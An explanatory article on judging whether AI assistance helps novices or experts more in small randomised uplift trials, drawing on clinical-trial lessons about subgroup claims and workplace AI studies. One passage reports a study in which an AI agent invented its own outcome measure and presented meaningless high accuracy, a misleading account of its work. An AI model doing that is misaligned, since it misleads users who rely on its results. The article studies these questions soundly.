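# Credible claims about who gains most from AI assistance in small randomised trials

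## What a subgroup claim says and which AI trials prompt one

An uplift trial is a randomised experiment that measures uplift, the improvement in people's performance at a task caused by access to an AI system. Researchers give about half of the volunteers an AI system as well as ordinary resources such as the internet, give the rest only the ordinary resources, and compare how the two groups perform. Many of these trials test skills that someone could misuse, such as breaking into computers or making viruses. Their backers include the UK AI Security Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

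The headline result of a trial of AI assistance is an average over all participants. Readers tend to want to know whether the AI helps some people more than others, such as beginners far more than experts or the reverse. An answer to that question is a subgroup claim. It takes more data to support than the average does, and it is easy to confuse with two similar-sounding claims.

### How an uplift trial works

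Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe what was then the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The cell, DNA and virus tasks made up the core sequence, a stand-in for building a virus from its genetic code. Participants received goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions for reaching the goals.

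An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the internet arm. If participants had chosen for themselves, the keener or more able ones might have favoured one arm, and nobody could have separated the effect of those traits from the effect of the help they got. Under random assignment, any remaining imbalance between the arms is due to chance, and statisticians can calculate how large such imbalances are likely to be.

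People in the internet arm (the control arm) could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read forums but not post. The organisers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries. The AI arm had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers off. The comparison therefore isolates what AI adds to internet access, which is a much tougher test than comparing AI with no resources at all. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

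Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but the people scoring their work did not. Two couriers who took no part in the scoring collected samples under coded names and mixed samples from the different arms before handing them to the scorers. This blinded scoring prevents scorers' hopes about AI from affecting the results.

On the cell task, 53 of 77 people in the AI arm succeeded (68.8%), against 42 of 76 in the internet arm (55.3%). The average effect is the difference between the arms, here 13.6 percentage points. Another 153 novices would have produced a somewhat different figure, so Hong and colleagues also give a 95% confidence interval, which runs from −1.8 to 28.1 points. If researchers repeated a trial many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true effect. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no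 difference. For the cell task it was 0.059, slightly above the conventional cutoff of 0.05 for statistical significance.

The researchers had chosen in advance completion of the whole core sequence as their main outcome. Four people in the AI arm completed it (5.2%), as did five in the internet arm (6.6%; p = 0.759). With only nine completions, the trial cannot rule out that AI helped. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have reversed the order. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The organisers had planned for rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were much harder than they expected.

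Other results mildly favour AI. The AI arm had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks (all but DNA assembly), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task (range 0.74 to 2.62), but the researchers built it after seeing how few people had finished. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap on the cell task was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant, but AI access may have influenced who kept coming, which weakens the comparison. The best guess is a modest benefit, though there may be none.

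It is also a guess about the models of mid-2025. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate.

### When the effect differs between groups

An average effect of 13.6 points could arise because AI helped everyone a little. It could equally arise because AI raised the success rate of half the participants by 27 points and did nothing for the others. Statisticians call variation of this second sort effect modification: the effect of a treatment varies across levels of some other variable. The variable, for instance prior expertise, is the effect modifier. Hong and colleagues recruited no experts, so an invented trial has to supply the numbers. Suppose its participants earn a score from 0 to 100, and these are the mean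 scores:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Experts | 60 | 70 | 10 |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

(45 − 20) − (70 − 60) = 15 points.

If AI had raised both groups' scores by the same amount, the interaction would be zero, however large that amount was. Here the interaction is 15 points of score. The claim has to include the scale because a different way of scoring the same performances would give a different number.

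The average effect in this invented trial depends on the mix of novices and experts. It is 17.5 points with equal numbers of each and 23.5 points with nine novices for every expert. Two teams could therefore test the same AI on the same task, make no mistakes, and still publish different average effects because they advertised for volunteers in different places.

A real trial adds two complications. Each of the four scores is an estimate with its own error, and all four errors contribute to the error in the interaction. The trial also randomises only access to the AI, not expertise. The effect within each row is therefore caused by AI access, but the difference between the rows only describes who gained more. Experts may also be older than novices, or less used to chatbots, and either could explain the gap.

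### Three claims that sound alike

"AI helps novices" is a claim about the top row of the table. It requires novices with AI and novices without, and nobody else. This is the claim that the trial of Hong and colleagues could test. (They also looked for effect modifiers among their novices, such as reasoning ability, and found none.)

The subgroup claim "AI helps novices more than experts" needs data on both novices and experts, each with and without AI. A trial that recruits only novices cannot support it, however much AI helps them.

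The claim "novices with AI reach expert level" compares novices with AI to experts without it. In the invented trial this claim is false, because novices with AI score 45 and unaided experts score 60, even though novices gain much more than experts do. The claim can also be true when novices don't gain more. If novices go from 10 to 55 and experts from 50 to 95, novices with AI outscore unaided experts, but both groups gain 45 points.

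The diagonal comparison produces striking headlines. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices sets of difficult questions and computer-based tasks, some with AI and some without. Experts had answered four of the question sets, and novices with AI outscored them on three. On one set, about troubleshooting work with viruses, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, while the experts scored 22.2%.

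The fourth cell is empty because the experts never had AI. Novices gained 22.6 points on that set. Experts would have had to reach 44.8% with AI to gain as much, and the data don't show whether they would have scored above or below that. The claim about expert level also needs some care, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices' time limits varied by task and ran to 13 hours for the longest. The results of Zhang and colleagues are therefore good evidence that AI helped their novices a great deal, weaker evidence of parity with experts, and no evidence on who gains more.

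### Other trials that invite the question

Most of the other evidence comes from tests of knowledge or from computer security, where trials are easier to run than in a laboratory. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) at the research institute RAND deliberately recruited people of different skill levels. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, the authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses.

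| Trial | Participants | Sample size | Comparison between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology novices | 57 | None possible: experts never had AI |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Novices and technical participants in cyber tasks | 157 | Yes, by skill tier |
| Yu and colleagues | Volunteers for an eight-hour penetration test | 40, in 20 pairs | Experience served to match the pairs; the main comparison is AI against no AI |

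OpenAI also recruited both experts and students for a biology trial in 2024. Of the trials in the table, only the one at RAND directly yields an interaction. On its easiest challenge, novices gained 18 percentage points and technical participants gained 5. Aguirre and colleagues themselves call this 13-point difference limited evidence.

Any such difference is also specific to the generation of AI tested. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to AI agents available in April 2026. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour, with instructions that took no real knowledge of security to write. Nearly all the human participants had failed the harder challenges, even with help from a 2025 chatbot. When an agent does most of the work, the user's skill presumably matters less, so a gap between novices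 and experts measured with chatbots may not appear with agents.

### Why the answer matters for misuse

People who assess the risk of misuse already use uplift results to estimate danger. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused disease outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. That estimate concerns novices. Whether experts gain more or less than novices affects how many people could become capable of serious harm and which of them would get there first.

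The case for worrying about novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose there are a million novices and a thousand experts. If AI raises each novice's chance of completing some dangerous task from zero to one in a thousand, about a thousand more people can do it. If AI raises each expert's chance from 50% to 80%, the change for each person is far bigger, but only about 300 more people can do it. Very few people in either group would want to cause harm, but if the share is about the same in both, novices still account for more of the additional people who are both willing and able.

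The argument for watching experts is that AI could make them dangerous before it makes novices dangerous. If the dangerous task requires a score of 65 in the table of invented scores, AI takes the average expert past that threshold, from 60 to 70. The average novice gains two and a half times as much but reaches only 45. Experts therefore become dangerous first despite their smaller uplift, and a government that waited for alarming results from novices would be waiting for the later signal. History gives this argument some support. People with graduate training worked on biological weapons for Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, and US investigators blamed the anthrax letters of 2001 on a government biodefence scientist.

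The two arguments are compatible. Both depend on the size of the effect in each group and the level each group starts from, not on novices gaining more than experts. These are hard to guess from first principles. Experts have less left to learn, which should shrink their gains. But they can ask sharper questions and notice when a model is wrong, and Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why AI has helped trained researchers more visibly than it helped the novices in their study.

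Trials with experts could answer the question, but few exist. Luca Righetti, who co-authored the laboratory trial, wrote for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the trial directly addressed only the threat of a novice using AI to do laboratory work otherwise beyond them. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define.

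## Why clinical trials learned to distrust subgroup findings

Medical researchers have spent decades asking which patients gain most from a treatment, and many of their answers later proved wrong, usually because the differences they found were due to chance. Most of their trials were larger than any uplift trial. Small trials are more prone to this error because they miss more of the real differences, so a larger share of the reported differences are due to chance.

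### How chance produces a difference

Suppose AI helps everyone equally. A researcher who tests for an interaction at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. With two independent tests, the chance of finding nothing both times is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. With k tests it is 0.95^k, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^k.

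If there are no real subgroup differences, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 23% for five independent tests, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. A trial that scores five tasks and records each participant's age, degree, coding experience and familiarity with chatbots already allows twenty tests, one for each pairing of a task with a characteristic.

The formula assumes independent tests. In a real trial, the same people contribute to all the tests, and those who do well on one task tend to do well on the next. False positives therefore tend to cluster, so the chance of getting at least one is somewhat lower than the formula gives, although the average number stays at 5% of the tests. *Statistics in Medicine — Reporting of Subgroup Analyses in Clinical Trials* (Wang, Lagakos and colleagues, 2007) describes a trial of calcium and vitamin D in 36,282 women. The trial's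 researchers looked at four kinds of fracture across 15 characteristics, and warned readers that chance alone could produce up to three significant interactions among the 60. Statistical corrections can reduce the risk of false positives, but only if researchers count every test they ran, including unpublished ones.

Researchers can also go wrong by testing each group separately. Each subgroup is smaller than the whole trial, so a treatment that works equally well for everyone will often fail to reach statistical significance in some of them. *Subgroup analysis in randomised controlled trials* (Rothwell, 2005) cites simulations in which 41% to 66% of subgroups wrongly appeared to gain nothing from a treatment that worked overall. In a trial of surgery on narrowed neck arteries, the benefit was significant only for patients born on certain days of the week. A test of whether the effect differed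 between days gave a p-value of 0.83, which is no evidence of a difference.

### Aspirin and the star signs

The best-known demonstration comes from ISIS-2, a trial of about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, published in the *Lancet* in 1988. Half received aspirin for a month and half a placebo, and aspirin clearly saved lives. According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, the journal's editors wanted a table of results by subgroup, and the researchers agreed on condition that its first line compared patients by star sign.

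| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| The other ten signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 of 8,587 (9.4%) | 1,016 of 8,600 (11.8%) |

Aspirin seemed to do nothing for people born under Libra or Gemini. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, explains that the researchers calculated aspirin's effect within each of the twelve star signs, then combined the signs where it looked least promising. At the other extreme, aspirin appeared to halve mortality among Capricorns.

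This finding would even have passed an interaction test, with a p-value that Rothwell puts at about 0.01. But that p-value is valid only if the researchers had chosen Libra and Gemini before seeing the data. Rothwell likens choosing them afterwards to betting on a horse after watching the race. If a treatment has the same true effect in twelve groups of equal size, and a researcher compares the worst two with the other ten, the p-value is typically around 0.03, so 0.01 is only slightly unusual.

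Nobody stopped giving aspirin to patients born under Libra. But dividing patients by age or previous illness, rather than star sign, gives results that sound sensible, and Peto complains that doctors around the world often believe and act on them.

### How published claims have fared

Sherry, Hahn and colleagues (2024) describe a subgroup claim that a later trial overturned in *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*. The ARTIST trial compared chemotherapy alone with chemotherapy plus radiotherapy after surgery for stomach cancer. It found no overall difference in disease-free survival, but patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes seemed to do better with radiotherapy. The evidence was a p-value within that group, without an interaction test or correction for multiple tests. ARTIST 2 then compared the treatments in patients with lymph-node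 disease and found no difference.

A subtler error is to mistake a smaller benefit for no benefit. Rothwell's list of subgroup claims that harmed patient care includes the belief that clot-dissolving drugs are useless more than six hours after a heart attack. An Italian trial had found no significant benefit in patients treated that late, but ISIS-2, which also tested one of these drugs, found that it reduced the odds of death among late-treated patients by about 18%. Early treatment does work better, so the benefit probably did differ between early-treated and late-treated patients.

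Surveys cited in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) found that 14% to 26% of trials and meta-analyses (studies that pool several trials) emphasise at least one possible effect modifier in their abstract or discussion.

The evidence behind claims of subgroup effects is usually thin. Sun, Briel and colleagues (2012), in *Credibility of claims of subgroup effects in randomised controlled trials*, examined 207 trials from 2007 that reported subgroup analyses. In 64 of them, the researchers claimed a subgroup effect on the main outcome. Sun and colleagues checked each claim against ten criteria, such as whether the researchers had stated the hypothesis in advance and whether other studies agreed, and 54 of the 64 claims met four or fewer. The researchers had correctly predicted the direction of the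 difference in only four trials and reported a significant interaction test in only six. Most of the other trial reports gave too little information to determine the result of such a test. Strong claims were little better supported, with three of 20 meeting more than five criteria.

A claim that fails a checklist may still be true, so a more direct check is to test it again, which researchers rarely do. Wallach, Sullivan and colleagues found 117 subgroup claims in the abstracts of 64 trials (*Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims*, 2017). A significant interaction test supported 46 of them. Other researchers had tried to corroborate just five of those 46, and in all five they found no significant difference between the groups.

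None of the five claims passed its retest, but five is a small sample. Even if 45% of such claims were true and every true one passed its retest, five failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. A retest that is too small can also miss a real difference. The record does show that a significant interaction in one trial is weak evidence by itself, and that most claims stay in the literature unchecked.

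More recent trials look no better. Sherry and colleagues reviewed 379 cancer trials published between 2004 and 2020, which tested a median of nine subgroup effects each. Only one trial corrected for multiple tests. The trials' researchers made 101 claims that effects differed between groups. On ICEMAN, a structured credibility rating, 94 of these claims scored low or very low and none scored high. Trials that missed their main goal also ran about two more subgroup tests on average than those that met it, as one would expect if disappointed researchers look for a group the treatment helped. Researchers whose uplift trial has a null main result face the same temptation.

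### Three decades of guidance

Statisticians were writing about these problems by the 1980s, and checklists for readers followed, from Salim Yusuf and colleagues in 1991 and from Andrew Oxman and Gordon Guyatt in 1992. Oxman and Guyatt's list covers most of what later ones contain. They advised readers to ask whether the difference is large and statistically significant, whether the hypothesis came before the analysis, and whether it was one of only a few. The other questions were whether the comparison was made within one study or between studies, whether the difference is consistent, and whether indirect evidence supports it. Sun and colleagues' ten criteria derive from these two lists. By 2020, Schandelmaier and colleagues had counted 30 sets of criteria, each with 3 to 21 items.

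Regulators and journals also wrote rules for subgroup analysis. *Subgroup analysis in clinical trials* (Cook, Gebski and Keech, 2004) cites a 2002 European regulatory paper on multiple testing, and the European Medicines Agency adopted a guideline specifically on subgroups in 2019. The *New England Journal of Medicine* audited a year of trials it had published before issuing guidelines in 2007. In 40 of the 59 trials with subgroup analyses, Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the researchers had planned any of them in advance. The journal then asked authors to state how many analyses they had planned and how many they had added later, to rely on interaction tests where possible, and to keep unplanned findings out of the abstract.

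CONSORT, the standard for reporting randomised trials, has similar requirements. Under the *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, researchers should separate the analyses they planned from those they thought of afterwards, and report how they accounted for multiple tests, or that they did not.

There is little evidence that all this advice has changed practice. Gabler, Duan and colleagues (2016) reviewed trials in leading general medical journals in a paper whose title begins "No improvement". Journals can require authors to disclose what they did, but by then the trial is over and it is too late to add a prediction or more participants.

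### The harm of not looking

Distrust of subgroup analysis can go too far. Rothwell answers the critics' slogan that subgroups kill people by arguing that "Not doing subgroup analyses has very probably killed more people." He gives no death counts, so the comparison is a judgement, but his examples of harm are real. For years doctors withheld statins, which lower cholesterol, from elderly patients because they doubted the drugs would work at that age. A subgroup analysis of a large trial showed that they did, which widened access to the treatment. Rothwell argues that widening access is the most common effect of subgroup analysis when the trial has enough patients.

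Some differences between subgroups are also so large that the average effect is misleading for all of them. Surgery on narrowed neck arteries is highly effective in patients with at least 70% narrowing, modestly effective at 50–69%, and harmful below 50%. In kidney transplantation, doctors suspected that a costly anti-rejection drug would mainly help patients whose immune systems were already primed to attack the new organ. In pooled data from five trials, the drug cut the rate of transplant failure by about 80% in those patients. In the other 85% of patients, it cut the rate by about 3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

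A p-value can't separate these cases from the flukes. In one of the neck-surgery trials, the benefit also appeared to vary with patients' month of birth, with a p-value below 0.001. The star-sign finding in ISIS-2 had a p-value of 0.01. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* (Schandelmaier, Schmitt and colleagues, 2020) discusses a colorectal cancer trial with the same p-value, in which the drug panitumumab appeared to prolong life in patients with normal RAS genes and shorten it in patients with mutated ones. The drug blocks a signal that passes through the RAS proteins, so there was a biological reason to expect mutations to matter, but there is no such reason for star signs.

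Researchers can also overlook a subgroup difference that is better supported than the ones they claim. Martínez-Puig, Báez-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension*, re-examined a trial of 326 patients, closer in size to an uplift trial than ISIS-2 was. The trial's researchers had made five strong subgroup claims, and Martínez-Puig and colleagues rated the credibility of all five as very low. They gave a moderate rating to a planned analysis about which the researchers had claimed nothing. That analysis suggested that the drug improved exercise capacity only in patients with high resistance in the blood vessels of the lungs, and its interaction p-value of 0.0009 remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

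Rothwell and Peto both recommend choosing very few comparisons before the trial starts and predicting which group will gain more. Peto is cautious about even a handful of planned comparisons and trusts a single one most. He adds that subgroup results can be steadier for a more frequent outcome, such as cancer recurrence, than for a rarer one, such as death. In an uplift trial where hardly anyone finishes the whole task, completion of intermediate steps could serve as the more frequent outcome.

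When a trial can't settle whether an effect differs between subgroups, Peto's usual default is to assume that the overall proportional effect applies roughly to everyone. That works well for drugs like aspirin, but it is less obviously right for AI assistance, where there are good reasons to expect expertise to matter. Prior expertise therefore deserves a planned test, which star signs never did. But some of those reasons suggest that novices would gain more, and others suggest that experts would. Because researchers can find a respectable explanation for either result, one they supply after seeing the data adds very little to the claim.

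## What larger trials of AI at work suggest about who gains most

Few uplift trials include experts, so researchers who want to predict whether novices or experts will gain more have to rely on other evidence. The most closely related large body of evidence comes from economists, who have tested AI assistance with consultants, programmers, customer-service agents and business owners. Weaker performers gained more in most of these studies, but stronger performers gained more in some, and differences between the tasks partly explain why.

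Either result makes sense in theory. In the invented trial described earlier, unaided novices score 20 and unaided experts 60. Suppose an AI system can score 70 alone and everyone hands in its answer. Novices then gain 50 points and experts gain 10. Now suppose instead that AI raises everyone's unaided score by a quarter. Novices gain 5 points and experts gain 15. AI replaces skill in the first case, which closes the 40-point gap between the groups, but multiplies skill in the second, which widens the gap to 50. Most real tasks probably fall in between, so it helps to look at how much of the gap remains once both groups have AI.

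### A trial designed to compare two groups

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,174 participants in Argentina, aged 25 to 45. Each received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business such as a cafeteria, then studied a short report, diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. The task took about 20 minutes, and good answers earned up to about $18 in gift cards. Roughly half of the participants, chosen at random, could consult an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

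The researchers registered their two groups before the trial. The 520 less educated participants had completed less than half of a degree or had never started one, and the 654 more educated participants had completed more than half. Registering the cutoff mattered because many Argentines enrol at university and leave early, so a researcher could otherwise have tried several cutoffs and kept the most striking. (A credibility rating such as ICEMAN would also ask whether they had correctly predicted the direction, which they treated as an open question.)

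The scores below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread, and the less educated participants without AI are set at zero.

| | Without AI | With AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.242 | 1.242 |
| More educated | 0.548 | 1.382 | 0.834 |

These are large effects. If scores followed a bell curve, a gain of 1.242 would lift an average less educated participant above about 89% of similar people without AI. The interaction is 1.242 − 0.834 = 0.408, with a standard error of 0.122, and is significant at the 1% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.65, so even a trial of this size leaves a lot of doubt about how much more the less educated gained. About a quarter of the original gap remained when both groups had AI, so AI came much closer to replacing skill than to multiplying it.

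A low ceiling on the score could produce the same pattern. If AI took everyone to full marks, the group that started lower would gain more because it had further to go. Cruces and colleagues checked how many people with AI scored between 9.75 and 10 out of 10. About 13% of the less educated did, and about 21% of the more educated. Most people were therefore below the ceiling, but a fifth of the more educated had little or no room left to improve, so a harder task might have shown a somewhat smaller difference between the two groups' gains.

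The grading could also have biased the result, because an AI model graded the answers and may have favoured text written by AI. Among those who used the assistant, 70% of the less educated pasted in its text whole, against 60% of the more educated. But two economics students regraded a tenth of the answers by hand, without knowing who had AI, and their scores correlated with the model's at above 0.9, so biased grading is an unlikely explanation.

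The advantage for the less educated did not extend to every outcome. AI saved them about one minute and the more educated about one and a half, but that difference could easily be chance. When participants then answered questions about the same task without AI, earlier access had helped the less educated slightly more, but that difference was not significant either (p = 0.398). The trial is strong evidence about the quality of assisted work on this task, but much weaker evidence about what people learn from AI.

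### Trials in which weaker performers gained more

Most other researchers have compared people within one occupation, sorting them by past performance or experience. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their jobs and let a random half use ChatGPT. Average time fell by 40% and writing quality rose by 18%. People who had performed worse beforehand gained more, which reduced inequality between workers.

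Cruces and colleagues summarise two larger studies with results in the same direction. Cui, Demirer and colleagues, in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, ran three field experiments with 4,867 software developers. Access to a coding assistant increased tasks completed by 26% on average, and by more among less experienced developers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI tool. Problems resolved per hour rose by 15% on average, by 30–34% among novice or less skilled agents, and hardly at all among the most experienced. This second study was not a randomised trial, so its figures depend more on how well the researchers adjusted for other changes.

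*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking contrast between weaker and stronger performers. The researchers tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, of whom 385 developed a new shoe, from first ideas to marketing copy. All of them first did a similar task without AI, and the researchers split them into a top and a bottom half by their scores on it. With GPT-4, the bottom half improved by about 43% and the top half by about 17%.

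These two percentages are weaker evidence than they look because they leave out the control group and compare only the first and second scores of people who all received AI in between. Some people land in the bottom half because they had a bad day and tend to do better next time with or without AI, while some in the top half were lucky and tend to do worse. This regression to the mean would make AI seem to help the bottom half more even if it helped everyone equally.

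Regression to the mean could have had a large effect here, because consultants in the same arm of the trial who scored a point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the second. AI may have weakened the link between the two scores, but luck probably played a part too. The remedy is to calculate the interaction between AI access and first-task score, which uses the control group as a comparison. Measuring gains in points would also help, since the same gain is a larger percentage for someone who starts lower.

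The other 373 consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers had designed to mislead GPT-4. The correct answer depended on details in interview notes that the model tended to miss. Of the consultants working without AI, 84% found it, compared with 60% to 71% of those using AI, depending on whether they had been trained to write instructions for the model. People who notice that the AI is wrong do better on such a task, which is a reason to expect experts to fare better with AI than novices do.

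### Studies that found the reverse

Two randomised experiments found larger gains among stronger performers. In one, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues offered AI business advice to entrepreneurs in Kenya. Cruces and colleagues report that access had no significant effect on average revenue or profit, but the average combined gains for entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well with losses for those whose businesses had been doing badly.

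Antonio Roldan ran the other experiment at a university debating competition. According to Esade's *Future of work*, randomly chosen students received ChatGPT to prepare for a series of one-on-one debates. The more able debaters gained more. In both experiments, AI could supply ideas, but participants had to choose among them and then do the hard work of running a business or answering an opponent themselves.

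The largest study to find that stronger performers gain more is observational. In *Who is Using AI to Code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) analysed data on more than 160,000 software developers and found gains concentrated among the experienced, the opposite of what Cui and colleagues found in their experiments. These developers chose whether and how to use AI. The experienced ones may have picked the jobs that suited it, or may have been improving faster anyway. The experiments are better evidence of what happens when an employer gives developers access, but the observational data may be better evidence of what people achieve once they have worked out their own ways of using the tool.

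*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of this literature, offers a way to reconcile the results by separating simple tasks from complex ones. It counts a task as complex if the task scores high on at least three of four features: the knowledge it requires, how unclear its goal is, how much its parts depend on each other, and how much context it needs. Novices tended to gain more on simple tasks, but the evidence on complex tasks was mixed. More than 70% of the experiments used simple tasks, so the apparent consensus that AI helps weaker performers most partly reflects how often simple tasks were studied.

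In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals the harder task of predicting which employees would leave a company, using data that did not record who had left. The AI agent usually invented a measure of leaving from some of the data and then predicted it from the same data, so its high accuracy was meaningless. Eleven of the 20 participants submitted work with this flaw. Experts more often broke the problem into steps and checked what the agent had done, while novices more often delegated. Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to get it wrong. Everyone had AI, so the study cannot show who gained more from it, but it suggests that the answer could depend on whether scorers reward finished work or correct work.

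Subject expertise may also be the wrong characteristic to look at. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with or without AI. Skill at getting good answers from the AI and checking them predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked this skill benefited little from AI or even did worse with it. The skill is a plausible effect modifier, but researchers need to measure it in both arms before the trial. If they infer it from how well people work with AI during the trial, their measure partly reflects the result it is supposed to predict.

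### Having access to AI and using it

All the randomised trials above assign access to AI, and people with access can choose not to use it. A group that uses AI more may therefore gain more from access, even if AI is no more helpful to it each time. An experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba shows how much the gain from access can differ from the gain from each use.

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 customer-service agents over four weeks in early 2024. About half, chosen at random, received an AI assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it. The researchers sorted agents into fifths by their average customer rating in the month before.

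| Agents by earlier rating | Chats in which they used AI | Effect of access on time to identify the problem | Effect of use on that time | Effect of access on rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | −6.4% | −15.5% | +0.81 |
| Second | 25.3% | −10.4% | −30.4% | +0.19 |
| Third | 21.9% | −10.9% | −37.0% | +0.08 |
| Fourth | 18.0% | −7.1% | −31.5% | −0.02 |
| Highest fifth | 18.3% | −3.9% | −16.7% | −0.28 |

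The effect of use is the estimated change if an agent went from using AI in none of their chats to using it in all of them. Ni and colleagues essentially divided the effect of access by the extra use that access produced. They started from access because it was assigned at random, whereas comparing users with non-users would have made AI look harmful, since weaker agents used it more. For the lowest fifth, the effect of access was 6.4% and the extra use was 0.393, which gives an effect of use of about 16%, close to the 15.5% from their fuller calculation. The method assumes that access does nothing for people who never use the AI, and the researchers found no sign of an effect among agents who had access and never used it.

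Access cut the time taken to identify a problem more for the weakest agents than for the strongest (6.4% against 3.9%), but the two groups gained about the same per use. Neither comparison is precise enough to rule out chance, but the estimates show how a difference in uptake can look like a difference in benefit. In the Argentina trial, uptake cannot explain why one group gained more, because access raised use by 70 percentage points among the less educated and 71 among the more educated, although some people without access seem to have used AI anyway.

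The effects on customer ratings look much larger, with a big gain for the weakest agents and a loss for the strongest. Regression to the mean is again a concern, because the researchers sorted agents by the same ratings they then tried to explain. An agent with a few unlucky ratings in the first month would tend to recover in the second. Ni and colleagues' regressions do not allow each fifth of agents its own change over time, so the estimated effect of the assistant may include some of that recovery. Among the weakest agents with access, the average rating rose by 0.80 points from one period to the next, almost exactly the estimated effect of 0.81.

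Measures other than ratings give some support to the loss among the strongest agents. Those who used AI spent longer away in other chats and replied more slowly, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes with the same problem. Some harm to top performers is therefore plausible, but the size of the contrast in ratings is not a reliable basis for prediction.

For misuse, the effect of using the AI is often more relevant than the effect of having access to it. Experts in a trial may ignore the AI because they can manage without it or because it annoys them. Someone determined to cause harm would have a stronger reason to persist. A trial that finds small gains from access among experts should therefore also report how much they used the AI.

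### What this implies for dangerous tasks

The tasks that worry biosecurity and cybersecurity researchers differ from most of these in ways that weaken the case for expecting novices to gain more. In the trial in Argentina, 64% of those who used the assistant submitted an answer that included AI text pasted in whole. Someone growing a cell culture can't do the work by pasting text. The laboratory sequence that Hong and colleagues tested had a clear goal, but it required specialist knowledge, its steps depended on each other, and much of the work was adapting to what happened at the bench. It would probably count as complex under del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' classification, and the evidence on complex tasks is mixed.

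Incentives and time also differ. Participants in workplace trials usually have minutes or hours and receive a small payment or a mention to their supervisor, while people planning serious harm could spend months. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that AI narrows differences in skill when time is short and widens them when people have plenty of it, which would favour experts in a long project.

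The range of skill among participants may matter most. Boston Consulting Group hires about 1% of its applicants, so even its bottom half is very capable, and every agent in the Alibaba experiment had less than a year in the job. The trial in Argentina covered a wider range, but the researchers chose a task that the less educated participants could complete unaided. Very few of Hong and colleagues' novices completed the core laboratory sequence, with or without AI. People who start that far from success can learn a lot from AI and still not finish, while experts who are already close need only a little help to finish.

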